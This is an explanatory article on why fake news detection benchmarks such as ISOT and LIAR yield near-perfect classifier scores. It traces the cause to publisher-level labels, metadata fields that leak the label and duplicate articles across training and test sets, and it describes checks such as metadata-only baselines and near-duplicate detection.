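# Why fake news classifiers score near 99 percent on benchmarks: leakage, duplicates, publisher cues and how to check for them

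## Fake news benchmarks and their reported scores

Fake news detection uses machine learning to try to sort news into fake and real automatically. Researchers mostly treat it as text classification. They train a program on thousands of articles labeled "fake" or "real", then test it on articles that were not in the training data. Interest grew after the 2016 United States presidential election. Fact-checkers cannot read everything that circulates on social media, and researchers hope that a program can pick out the likely fakes so that fact-checkers have fewer articles to check.

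Researchers compare programs on benchmarks, which are public datasets with fixed labels. Papers report that classifiers get about 99 percent of articles right on some benchmarks, and a few report 100 percent. The meaning of such a score depends on how people built the benchmark, what the classifier computes and how the scoring works.

### Collecting, labelling and splitting

To build a benchmark, researchers collect text from news sites, social media or fact-checking sites and decide which items are fake. The easiest way is to label every article from a site with a reputation for making things up as fake, without reading each one. This method works for large datasets. NELA-GT-2018, one release in a family of collections labelled by publisher, holds about 713,000 articles, according to *Fake News Detection* (2026), a survey of the field's datasets.

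Other datasets label individual stories. FakeNewsNet takes its labels from PolitiFact, a US site that checks political claims, and from GossipCop, which covered entertainment news. LIAR, which Wang (2017) introduced in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, labels individual claims. It contains 12,836 short statements from debates, interviews, TV ads and Facebook posts. A PolitiFact editor had rated each statement on a six-point scale (pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true, true) and supported the rating with a written report and links to documents.

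Articles in the ISOT corpus, the source of many of the 99 percent scores, are labelled by publisher. The corpus is named after the Information Security and Object Technology research lab at the University of Victoria, which compiled it (Haroon, 2026, *When Benchmarks Mislead*). All 21,417 real articles come from one news agency, Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones come from various websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Most of the 44,898 articles date from 2016 and 2017 and deal with politics or world affairs. Each has a title, a body, a subject and a date. The compilers did not correct the errors or odd punctuation in the fake articles. The corpus does not record which site each fake article came from, which makes some obvious checks impossible.

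Kaggle, a dataset-sharing platform, distributes the corpus as "Fake and Real News", and researchers still use it. In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) trained two neural networks on it and described it as having "high quality".

Researchers divide the articles into a training set to train the classifier, often a validation set to choose between versions of it, and a test set to produce the final score. Most papers assign articles to these sets at random, which is called a random split. Siwek and colleagues used 63 percent for training, 7 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing; 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing is also common. Researchers hold back a test set because a classifier can memorise the articles it was trained on. *Automated Fake News Detection System* (Al-obaidi and Çağlıkantar, 2024) describes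 an earlier combination of decision-tree models that scored 99.8 percent on the LIAR statements it had trained on and 44.15 percent on those it had not.

### Two kinds of classifier

The simpler kind counts words. A weighting scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in an article, and less weight the more articles contain it. In one common version, a word that occurs *c* times in an article gets a weight of (1 + ln *c*) × (ln((1 + *N*)/(1 + *d*)) + 1), where *N* is the number of training articles and *d* is the number that contain the word. With 27,177 training articles, the second factor is about 1.7 for a word in half of them and about 7.9 for a word in 26.

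A linear model then learns one number per word, positive if the word goes with fake articles and negative if it goes with real ones. To classify an article, it multiplies each word's weight by that word's learned number, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are the usual choices. Some versions also count pairs of neighbouring words, but these models use almost no other information about word order and cannot follow or check an argument.

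The more elaborate kind is the transformer, a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depend on the surrounding words. Developers first train it on a huge amount of general text, for instance by hiding words and training the network to predict them. A researcher then fine-tunes it by training it a little further on the labelled news. BERT is the best-known transformer of this type, and RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT are related models. The LSTM, a neural network that processes a text one word at a time, falls between the two kinds in age and complexity.

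### What the scores measure

A confusion matrix compares a classifier's predictions with the labels. The one below shows how a linear TF-IDF model performed on 7,766 test articles. It comes from an audit of ISOT in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* by Verma (2026), an independent researcher.

| | Classified as fake | Classified as real |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fake | 3,536 | 44 |
| Labelled real | 24 | 4,162 |

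Accuracy is the share of all articles for which the model's output matches the label (7,698 of 7,766, or 99.1 percent). Precision is the share of articles classified as fake that are labelled fake (3,536 of 3,560, or 99.3 percent). Recall is the share of articles labelled fake that the model classified as fake (3,536 of 3,580, or 98.8 percent). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) (here 0.990). Some papers average the F1 of both classes and call the result macro F1.

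The class prior is the share of test items that are fake, 46.1 percent in this case, and precision depends heavily on it. If the same model classified 10,000 articles of which only 100 were fake, with the same error rates as before, it would catch about 99 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 57 real articles. Precision would drop from 99 percent to roughly 64 percent. Accuracy would hardly change, and a program that labeled every article real would also be 99 percent accurate.

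Two other measures, ROC-AUC and average precision, depend only on how articles are ranked from most to least suspicious, not on the cut-off. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article ranks above a randomly chosen real one, so a random ranking gives about 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each fake article in the ranked list, and a random ranking gives a value close to the proportion of articles that are fake. If four articles are ranked fake, real, fake, real, three of the four fake–real pairs are in the right order, so ROC-AUC is 0.75. Precision is 1 at the first fake article and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. Verma's linear model scored 0.9995 on both measures.

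### A sample of reported results

Scores like these are common on ISOT. The table adds results from *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023), which compares twelve models that take only the articles' titles as input.

| Study | Classifier | Text used | Reported score on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon | Logistic regression and SVM on TF-IDF | Title and body | F1 1.000 for both |
| Haroon | XLM-RoBERTa | Title and body | F1 1.000 |
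| Verma | Linear model on TF-IDF | Title and body | F1 0.9905 |
| Verma | DistilBERT | Title and body | F1 0.9993 |
| Al-obaidi and Çağlıkantar | LSTM | Title and body | Accuracy 99.95% |
| *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* | RoBERTa and three other transformers | Title only | Accuracy 99.9% |
| *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* | SVM on TF-IDF | Title only | Accuracy 95.2% |

Haroon's three perfect scores are probably rounded, since the caption to the matching confusion matrices calls the classification "near-perfect". Verma's figures come from a version of the corpus without repeated articles or the word "Reuters", and removing these barely lowered the scores.

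The close agreement between these scores is odder than the height of any one of them. On full articles, a weighted word count scores within a point of a transformer, even though the transformer can in principle use meaning and the word count mostly cannot. Verma also tried naive Bayes, an even cruder method that treats words as independent of each other, and it reached an F1 of 0.956. If the task required judging whether events happened, one would expect the cruder methods to score much lower.

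Datasets other than ISOT also have scores in this range. Al-obaidi and Çağlıkantar also report 99.97 percent on FakeNewsNet, with a network that combines two older designs. None of the twelve models in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* scored above 85.3 percent on that dataset. The choice of network probably doesn't account for a gap of nearly 15 points, and differences in how the two teams prepared the data seem a likelier cause.

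Results on WELFake, which combines four older datasets, are lower by varying amounts. Alzubaidi and Alawady (2025) report 92.74 percent accuracy in *SBERT-Based Stacking Ensemble Model for Fake News Detection*, while Haroon's fine-tuned transformer reached an F1 of 0.986.

### Why such scores invite suspicion

The text of a claim rarely shows whether the claim is true. In one LIAR statement, Donald Trump said that US gross domestic product had fallen "below zero" in the last quarter and that "its never below zero". PolitiFact checked government and academic statistics, found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years, and rated the claim "pants on fire". A classifier that sees only the sentence has to rely on how false political statements tend to be worded and any facts it learned in earlier training.

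LIAR has six ratings, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 20.8 percent of the time. In the first results on the dataset, Wang's SVM had an accuracy of 25.5 percent, and the best text-only model, a convolutional neural network, had 27.0 percent. Adding the speaker's name, party, job and record, among other things, raised accuracy to 27.4 percent.

Later scores are higher, but most are for an easier version of the task with two classes instead of six. *Dac-Fake* (2025), in its review of earlier work, lists a system whose SVM scored 61 percent on LIAR and 96 percent on another fake news dataset. In *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* the best transformer reached 69.7 percent after the researchers removed the "barely true" and "half true" statements. Al-obaidi and Çağlıkantar cite one LIAR score of 89 percent, far above the rest.

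Text length cannot explain much of the gap between ISOT and LIAR scores. LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles about 400, and a longer text gives a classifier more to work with. But in the titles-only experiment, the same models classified short texts into two classes on both datasets, and RoBERTa still scored 99.9 percent on ISOT titles and 67.4 percent on LIAR statements.

Disagreement over the labels also limits how well anyone should be expected to score on LIAR. Wang's team checked whether they agreed with PolitiFact's ratings on a random sample of its reports, and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they were choosing among six about equally common ratings, they agreed with PolitiFact on about 85 statements in 100. They had PolitiFact's own analysis in front of them, so two people who started from scratch would probably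 agree less often. A classifier that matched LIAR's labels 99 percent of the time would agree with PolitiFact more often than careful readers of its evidence did, so that score would need an explanation.

### How a label can be easy to predict and still be wrong

ISOT has no such limit, because nobody judged its articles individually. Every article from Reuters is labeled "real". Siwek and colleagues illustrate one of their methods with a Reuters item that ISOT labels "real" even though it reprints a batch of Trump's tweets under a notice that Reuters "has not edited the statements or confirmed their accuracy".

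Suppose a dataset labels all 1,000 articles from a disreputable site fake and all 1,000 from a good newspaper real, but 300 of the site's articles are accurate (sports results, rewritten agency copy) and 20 of the newspaper's are wrong. A classifier that has learned only to tell the two outlets apart scores 100 percent. A perfect judge of truth would disagree with 320 of the labels and score 84 percent. The test labels contain the same kind of errors as the training labels, so a classifier that repeats those errors scores higher than one that gets the facts right.

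Telling outlets apart is also much easier than judging whether a story is true. Publishers have house styles, recurring phrases, favourite topics and punctuation habits that appear in nearly everything they publish. Researchers call such features shortcuts because they predict the labels in the dataset but have no bearing on whether the news is true.

Verma splits each article into *s*, the traces its publisher leaves on the text, and *c*, the content that bears on whether it is true. In ISOT, real and fake articles come from entirely separate sets of publishers, so *s* carries nearly all the information needed to predict the label *y*. The mutual information between *s* and *y*, written I(*s*; *y*), is far higher in ISOT than in the articles a classifier would have to label in practice.

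Training on ISOT cannot fix this, even with more articles of the same kind or a bigger model, because no publisher in ISOT has both true and false articles. A rule based on *s* and a rule based on *c* would therefore fit the training data equally well, and the model learns whichever is easier to extract.

Publisher-level labels are still useful. Fact-checking 713,000 articles by hand is impractical, and the labels are informative on average because unreliable sites presumably publish more falsehoods than Reuters does. A classifier that recognises the output of known bad sites might also be useful, for instance when someone reposts the text without a link. If there is a link, the web address identifies the site better. But detecting fake news is a different task, and a score on ISOT is weak evidence that a classifier can do it.

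### Data leakage

Faults like these are known as data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, caused by how people collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. The relationship doesn't exist outside the dataset, so the test score is usually too high. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, an AI Snake Oil newsletter post that discusses the same paper, compares leakage to teaching to the test, or to "giving away the answers before an exam".

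Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three groups, with eight types in all.

The first group is a lack of clean separation between training and test data. At worst, there is no test set. More often, a researcher runs a preparatory step, such as filling in missing values or picking the most useful features, on all the data, so the model gets information about the test items before it is tested. Duplicates belong here too, because a model can classify a test article correctly by remembering a copy from the training set. ISOT contains thousands of repeated articles.

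The second group, which has no subtypes, is the use of features that the model should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. ISOT's subject field reveals the label just as clearly, and the word "Reuters" in the text does so nearly as clearly. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task, and deciding takes knowledge of the subject, so it can't be checked automatically.

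The third group covers test sets that do not match the study's claims. Some of the test data may predate the training data, although the model is supposed to predict the future. Or the training and test items may not be independent, as when a medical model is tested on new images of patients it was trained on, and the study then claims that it works for new patients. A random split of ISOT has the same flaw, because articles from the same publishers end up in both the training and test sets.

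The remaining type is biased sampling. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work on autism diagnosis in which researchers left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest. ISOT arguably does this on a large scale, since it combines articles from one of the world's largest news agencies with articles from blacklisted sites and includes nothing in between, such as partisan magazines that are mostly accurate or decent local papers that got a story wrong. Dropping the middle ratings from LIAR is a milder case.

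Some people would not call this last group leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier classifications left out sampling bias, but they include it because it has the same cause and effect as the other types. They distinguish it from an ordinary failure to generalise, where someone applies a result that holds for one population to another. Which of the two applies depends on what a paper claims. A random split of ISOT, once the duplicates are removed, is a reasonable test of the claim that a model separates Reuters articles from articles on these websites. If the paper claims instead that the model detects fake news, the test set comes from the wrong population and the score is affected by leakage.

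Leakage is also common outside news research. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, across 17 fields, that together identified 294 affected papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers at its latest update in May 2024. They treat the 2023 count as a lower bound because most reviewers read the articles but not the code. None of the 41 reviews is about fake news detection, so the total can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in that field.

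Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage. They say nobody could have found any of those errors just by reading the papers.

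## Data fields that reveal the label

News datasets are usually tables with a row for each item and, beside the text, columns of metadata such as the date, topic or speaker. Sometimes a column restates the label under another name, so joining the metadata to the text before training can reveal the label, even though the step looks harmless. A classifier that gets such a column doesn't need the text. In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, it has a feature that it should not have.

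### ISOT's subject and date fields

ISOT comes as two files, one of fake articles and one of real ones, and an article's label is just the file it came from. Each file also has its own list of subjects, which Verma counted:

| Subject | Real articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| politicsNews | 11,272 | 0 |
| worldnews | 10,145 | 0 |
| News | 0 | 9,050 |
| politics | 0 | 6,841 |
| left-news | 0 | 4,459 |
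| Government News | 0 | 1,570 |
| US_News | 0 | 783 |
| Middle-east | 0 | 778 |

No subject occurs in both classes. The field also doesn't reliably indicate topic, since a real article about a Senate vote might be labeled "politicsNews" and a fake one about the same vote "politics".

Verma trained a classifier on this field alone. It scored an F1 of 1.000 on held-out articles, with a vocabulary of nine words. A rule that labels articles marked "politicsNews" or "worldnews" as real and all others as fake would do just as well.

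The date field reveals less. Verma found that 2,926 of the fake articles, about 12 percent, fall outside the period that the real articles cover. Labeling only those articles fake would classify 54.2 percent of the corpus correctly, compared with 52.3 percent for labeling everything fake. A classifier could do better if fake and real articles are unevenly spread within the shared period, or if the date format differs between the two files. *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000*, a blog post on the same corpus, reports that software could parse only 33,285 of the 44,898 dates. The post does not break down the failures by class, and anyone using the field should do that first.

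### Speaker history in LIAR

LIAR has a less obvious case. Each statement comes with the speaker's "credit history", which counts how many of the speaker's statements PolitiFact rated pants on fire, false, barely true, half true and mostly true, but not how many it rated true. Mitt Romney's, for example, is (19, 32, 34, 58, 33). Wang points out that these counts include the statement the classifier has to judge.

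Suppose PolitiFact has rated only one statement by a county official, and rated it false. The official's history is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the position of the 1 gives the label. If the rating had been "true", the history would be all zeros, which also gives the label because any other rating would have added a 1. With two rated statements, the history narrows the label to at most two options. Romney has 176 counted ratings, so the current one makes almost no difference to his history.

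The leak therefore matters most for speakers with few ratings, and LIAR has many of them. *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reports 3,341 speakers for LIAR's 12,836 statements. The average is fewer than four statements per speaker, and prolific politicians pull it up.

Wang tells researchers to subtract the current label from the history before using it. The county official's history then becomes all zeros, whatever the rating was. But according to the column descriptions in *The extended LIAR dataset for fact-checking and fake news detection*, the data file lists the counts in the order barely true, false, half true, mostly true, pants on fire, which differs from the order in Wang's paper. Someone who follows the paper's order will often subtract from the wrong column.

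Researchers also disagree about what the field contains. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) describes the counts as covering only the training set, which would exclude the ratings of test statements. Wang's paper and the column descriptions both contradict this. One way to settle this is to find test speakers with only one rated statement and check whether each speaker's history matches that statement's label.

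Even correct subtraction leaves a trace of the label. Romney's half-true statements would have a 57 in the fourth position, while his other statements would have a 58. A flexible model that has seen enough of his statements in training could learn to infer the label from whichever count is one lower than usual. The difference is tiny, so this may be rare in practice.

The counts also seem to include ratings the speaker received after making the statement. *Dataset Truthfulness Counts*, a question from the user thecoder5311 on a dataset-sharing site, gives the example of a statement that Hillary Clinton had voted "to give George Bush the benefit of the doubt on Iran". The statement presumably dates from the 2008 primaries, soon after LIAR's coverage begins, yet two of the speaker's counts are 160 and 163. Nobody could plausibly have collected that many ratings by then, so most of them must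 have come later.

In 2024, Xu and Kechadi released LIAR2, a larger version of the dataset with about 23,000 statements. The *LIAR2* page on Papers With Code 2, a community catalogue of datasets and scores, lists results for each field. The table shows these alongside two earlier results on LIAR. All are test accuracies on the six-way task.

| Source | Dataset | Text only | Text and history |
|---|---|---|---|
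| Wang | LIAR | 27.0% | 24.1% |
| Long and colleagues | LIAR | 24.5% | 36.8% |
| Papers With Code 2 | LIAR2 | 32.0% | 52.4% |

The history made Wang's model slightly worse, but it added 12 points for Long and colleagues. In their experiment, the speaker's party, location and job title each added 0.2 points or less. Long and colleagues do not mention subtracting the current label from the history. If they didn't, that could explain the different results, but so could the design of the networks.

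On LIAR2, a model given only the speaker's history was right 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.0 percent for a model given only the statement. The most common rating, "false", makes up 28.8 percent of the dataset, so the wording of the statement added very little. A model given every field scored 70.2 percent, and one given every field except the statement scored slightly higher, at 71.8 percent.

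Neither this listing nor the dataset card, *LIAR2* by chengxuphd, mentions subtracting the current rating from the counts. The 50.6 percent could reflect real differences between speakers, leaked labels or both. Training the history-only model twice, once with the current rating counted and once without, would show roughly how much each contributes.

The most informative field in LIAR2 is the "justification", which gave 61.2 percent accuracy by itself. This is the fact-checkers' explanation of their rating. It doesn't exist until they have checked the statement, so a model that needs it cannot help them decide what to check. (A program that searches the web for evidence has the same problem if it finds the published fact-check.)

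### The metadata-only baseline

The quickest way to find fields like these is to keep the same training and test sets, delete the title and body, and train a simple model on the remaining columns. If the model beats the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, testing each column separately shows which one is responsible. Verma estimates that each of these checks takes a few minutes of computing time.

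The idea has a precedent in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) found that a model given only the second sentence was right 59.8 percent of the time on SNLI, a standard benchmark for the task, although the second sentence alone should not be enough to determine the answer. With only the first sentence, it was right 33.7 percent of the time, about chance.

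For ISOT, *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* compares five versions on the same 1,993 test articles:

| Input | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 50.2% | 0.668 |
| Title | 93.1% | 0.931 |
| Title and body | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| Title, body and subject | 100% | 1.000 |
| Subject and date only | 100% | 1.000 |

The first row shows that giving every article the same label yields an F1 of 0.668 even though only half the labels are correct, so a metadata model with an F1 of 0.67 may have learned nothing.

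The table also shows how easily a leak can go unnoticed. Adding the subject field to the title and body raised the score from 0.998 to 1.000, a difference of about four errors in 1,993 articles. A paper that reported 1.000 would hardly stand out from others, even though its model could be using only the subject field and none of the article text.

If a model scores perfectly using only the metadata, those columns determine the label, and the scores of any model that receives them can't be interpreted. This doesn't discredit models that don't receive them. ISOT classifiers that receive only the title and body still score around 99 percent, which the subject field cannot explain.

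A field that scores above the majority rate but well below perfect, such as LIAR2's speaker history, is harder to interpret. It may leak the label for some items, or it may be a legitimate but weak clue. Telling which requires checking how the values were produced.

A low score on the metadata check does not prove that the full system uses the evidence it is given. Shao divides the accuracy of the metadata-only model by that of the full system, and shows with an artificial example how this ratio can mislead. The example imitates HotpotQA, a benchmark that pairs each question with passages of evidence. The ratio was 0.643, which looks moderate, but shuffling the passages among the questions did not change accuracy at all. The system was not using the evidence, and the ratio had given no clear sign of this.

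The ratio itself is part of the problem, because it is 1.0 whether both models are right half the time or 80 percent of the time. Subtracting the majority rate *c* from both accuracies gives (*A*_meta − *c*)/(*A*_full − *c*), the share of the improvement over *c* that metadata alone can achieve. In the artificial example this was only 0.03, so the corrected figure would have been even more reassuring. Shao built the example to show that this failure is possible and found no natural benchmark that behaves the same way, so it may not be common.

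A researcher could do the same with news by shuffling the texts of test articles while leaving their metadata and labels in place. If accuracy hardly drops, the model was relying on the metadata. Trying more than one model is useful because the results can differ widely. On SNLI, shuffling the first sentences changed a TF-IDF model's accuracy by about one point but lowered BERT's by 37 points. A researcher who tested only the TF-IDF model would have wrongly concluded that the first sentences don't matter.

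### When a speaker's record is fair evidence

People judge claims partly by who makes them. An editor has good reason to be careful with a surprising claim from someone with 19 pants-on-fire ratings, and it seems reasonable to let a classifier use the same information. Sitaula, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility-based Fake News Detection*, argue that information about sources and authors, including an author's past association with fake news, can be a strong indicator of credibility.

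A speaker's record is fair evidence if it was available before PolitiFact rated the statement. LIAR's history field isn't fair evidence by that standard because it includes the current rating and apparently later ones. A clean version would count only earlier ratings. Wang lists no statement dates among LIAR's fields, but LIAR2 has a date field, so researchers could rebuild the histories for at least the statements in that dataset.

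Even a clean record has limits. PolitiFact chooses what to check, and *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* gives the example of a speaker whose controversial false statements get checked while many uncontroversial true ones do not. A newly created bot account has no record. At any given moment, the record is also the same for everything a speaker says, so it cannot separate that speaker's true statements from the false ones. It therefore makes sense to report scores with and without the record, as Long and colleagues do. Their best model reached 41.5 percent with it and 27.9 percent without it.

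The same reasoning applies to any column. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for studies that use machine learning, asks researchers to justify that each input is legitimate for the task and doesn't lead to leakage. A practical first step is to ask whether the field would exist, with the same value, at the moment of prediction. ISOT's subject field fails this test because a new article doesn't come with a subject from either of the two files' lists. LIAR's speaker history would exist for a known politician but with different numbers, and LIAR2's justification would not exist yet.

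Every new article has a date, but ISOT's date field is still a shortcut. Fake articles fall outside the period of the real ones because of how the compilers collected the two files, and that pattern won't hold for next year's news. Even when new articles will also have a field, researchers need to ask why it predicts the label.

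## Train-test overlap: duplicates, templates and preparation errors

Deleting the metadata columns does not stop every leak, because a dataset can contain the same article more than once. News sites repost each other's stories, and the programs that collect articles sometimes save a page twice. A random split assigns each copy separately, so one copy often ends up in the training set and another in the test set, where the classifier can recognise it.

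If 80 percent of the data is randomly assigned to training, each copy of an article has a 20 percent chance of landing elsewhere. For a test article that occurs *k* times in the dataset, the chance that at least one of the other *k* − 1 copies is in the training set is therefore about 1 − 0.2^(*k*−1). That is 80 percent for an article that occurs twice, 96 percent for three times and 99.2 percent for four.

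Drawing a new random split doesn't help, because it is just as likely to put copies of the same item in both the training and test sets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found a copy or near-copy in the training set for 35.2 percent of test images and 35.4 percent of validation images. The rate varied by document type, from 2 percent for file folders to 82 percent for specifications.

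### Repeated articles in ISOT

Verma counted 6,251 repeated article bodies in ISOT, 6,026 of them in the fake file. In a random split with 70 percent of the articles in training, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4 percent) appeared word for word in the training set.

The odds above give nearly the same figure. Verma's text cleaning leaves 44,889 articles, of which 38,826 are distinct and 6,063 are extra copies. If every repeated article appeared exactly twice, 12,126 articles (27 percent) would have a duplicate. Each duplicate has a 70 percent chance of being in the training set, so about 18.9 percent of the test set would have a copy there.

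The number of duplicates depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Repeats in ISOT |
|---|---|
| Body | 6,251 |
| Title and body, after cleaning | 6,063 |
| Whole row, including subject and date | 211 |

The last figure, 211 "exact duplicates", comes from *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000*, which apparently compared whole rows. Most repeated articles therefore seem to have the same title and body but a different subject or date, perhaps because a site filed one story under several headings. A standard duplicate check on the table would remove 211 rows and leave more than 5,800 copies.

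Comparing only the bodies, by contrast, overcounts duplicates. In ISOT, 835 fake articles have a body of fewer than 50 characters, and many of these are empty or nearly so. Two articles with empty bodies count as copies even if their titles are completely different.

Comparing title and body together avoids this but misses stories that reappear under a slightly different headline. For example, two Reuters stories in ISOT open with the same sentence, but one is headed "U.S. lawmakers seek temporary extension to internet spying program" and the other has "temporarily" in place of "temporary". Verma's method finds only identical texts, so 19.4 percent is a lower bound.

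Some researchers still skip this step. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) randomly split all 44,898 ISOT articles into 40,415 for training and 4,483 for testing, and reported an F1 of 0.999. Given that split and Verma's counts, roughly 24 percent of the test articles would have had an exact copy in the training set.

### How much copies can raise a score

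Let *d* be the share of test articles that have a copy in the training set, and *a* the classifier's accuracy on the rest. If the classifier always labels the copied articles correctly, its overall accuracy is *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*. The copies add *d*(1 − *a*) to the score, so they inflate it most when the classifier is bad at new articles.

| Accuracy on new articles (*a*) | Copied share needed for a score of 99% | Points added by an overlap of 19.4% |
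|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.7% | 5.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 98% | 50% | 0.4 |

A classifier that gets 70 percent of new articles right would need copies of about 97 percent of the test set in its training data to score 99 percent. ISOT's overlap is far lower, so exact duplicates cannot explain the scores on it. But on a harder dataset, the same overlap could add several percentage points, which is often more than a new method's reported improvement over an earlier one.

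Verma found that removing the duplicates lowered the F1 of a logistic regression model from 0.9935 to 0.9865, or 0.70 points. If F1 behaves roughly like accuracy here, copying alone should account for at most 0.26 points of that drop, given an *a* of 0.9865 and an overlap of 19.4 percent. The rest probably comes from other effects of de-duplication, which also shrinks the training set, lowers the share of fakes from 52 to 46 percent and changes which articles are in the test set.

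Verma writes that roughly a fifth of the test score reflects memorised text. That seems too strong. Copied articles make up a fifth of the test set, but they raise the score by less than one point because the model would have classified nearly all of them correctly anyway.

The formula also assumes that models recall copied articles perfectly, which they often don't. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) looked at ReCoRD, a test in which a language model reads a news passage and fills in a missing name. For some questions, the model's training data held a near-duplicate of the passage, often including the missing name. Accuracy was 84 percent on those questions and 70 percent on the others. If a model gets copied items right with probability *m*, the score becomes *dm* + (1 − *d*)*a*. With these figures, the score could not exceed 84 percent even if every item were copied.

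Removing duplicates did not consistently lower the scores in one experiment. *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* (2019) used Weibo-16, a set of posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Grouping similar texts reduced the fake posts from 2,312 to 1,355, while the 2,351 real posts contained no duplicates. The table gives the accuracy of two neural networks, BiGRU and the more elaborate HSA-BLSTM, which also uses readers' comments.

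| Training data | Test data | BiGRU | HSA-BLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| De-duplicated | Original | 80.7% | 87.3% |
| De-duplicated | De-duplicated | 82.2% | 85.5% |

The top and bottom rows are hard to compare because removing 957 fake posts raises the accuracy of always answering "real" from 50 to 63 percent. On macro F1, which depends less on the class balance, BiGRU gained 1.4 points and HSA-BLSTM lost 0.5. The test sets have fewer than 1,000 posts each, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

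*Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* offers the further explanation that a network gives similar posts similar predictions, so it gets groups of copies right or wrong together. A rumour with 40 copies in the test set counts as 40 correct answers or 40 mistakes, although it is only one test of the classifier. Duplicates can therefore make a score erratic as well as too high.

### Near-duplicates and templates

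Many repeats are near-duplicates rather than exact copies. A site may take an agency story, change the headline and cut the last three paragraphs. Templated items share fixed wording and differ only in names, dates or numbers. Official COVID-19 case tallies are a typical example, because a health agency may post the same sentence every day with new figures.

A classifier trained on 200 such tallies labelled real will recognise the next one, and it would probably label the same sentence real even if someone posted it with an invented number.

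Some of the real articles in ISOT follow a template. The Reuters reprints of Trump's tweets all carry the same notice, and seven of them date from December 21 to 29, 2017 alone. The tweets differ, but the notice is enough to identify the series.

The most extreme measured case of duplication is "pink slime" journalism, networks of sites that imitate local newspapers and fill their pages with automatically produced stories. In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) drew 40,000 articles at random from a collection of 7.9 million. Removing articles that were too similar to others shrank the sample by 76 percent, while the same procedure removed only 10 percent of ordinary local news. Many of the repeats were crime or petrol price reports in which only the place and the statistics changed.

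Even 76 percent probably understates the repetition in the full collection. The sample covers about one article in 200, so if a sampled story had one other copy, that copy would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of being in the sample too. Most of the removed articles must have come from templates that the sites had used hundreds or thousands of times. A small sample is therefore a poor way to estimate the number of ordinary duplicates in a large dataset.

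Other collections have much lower duplicate rates. *Yesterday's News* (2024) found that about 1.5 million of 6.7 million articles from the NELA-GT collections, or 22 percent, were duplicates. *GRaMuFeN* (2023) reports that cleaning and de-duplication reduced a set of Twitter posts from the MediaEval verification benchmark by 3 percent, from 12,237 to 11,817.

Some duplicates aren't news. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) examined CC News, a large collection of web articles, and found that 11 percent had the same body as another article from the same site. Examples include a standard disclaimer about care homes and a message thanking the reader for submitting a review. More than half of the duplicates had unique titles, so comparing titles would have missed them. In a dataset with publisher-level labels, a classifier that memorises such a notice can label every page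 that carries it.

Fake articles often have more copies than real ones. *We Built a Fake News & Click-bait Filter* (2018) describes a Bulgarian training set of 2,815 articles, in which one article appears 45 times. It reports duplicates for 1,018 of the 1,940 fake articles (52 percent) and 322 of the 875 real ones (37 percent). The paper attributes this to fake news publishers often running several websites with the same content. Overlap therefore raises a classifier's recall on fake articles more than its score on real ones.

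Copies can also lower a score. Some researchers produce fake stories by altering real ones, such as by swapping a name or reversing an outcome, so the two versions share nearly all their words but have opposite labels. If the real version is in the training set and the fake one is in the test set, a model that relies on memorized text will mislabel the fake one. When such a dataset is split randomly, these pairs lower the score while other overlap raises it, and readers can't tell from the overall score how large either effect is.

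### Finding near-duplicates

The usual method starts by cutting each text into overlapping pieces called shingles. For example, the sentences "The state reported 412 new cases on Monday" and "The state reported 398 new cases on Monday" each have six three-word shingles, the first of which is "the state reported". The number appears in three of them, so the sentences share only the other three.

Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles two texts share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. Here it is 3/9, or 0.33, although a person would call the sentences almost identical. If one word changed in a 400-word article with no repeated phrases, the similarity would still be about 0.985, so short templates are harder to detect than long ones. Replacing all numbers with one symbol before the comparison would make the two tallies identical.

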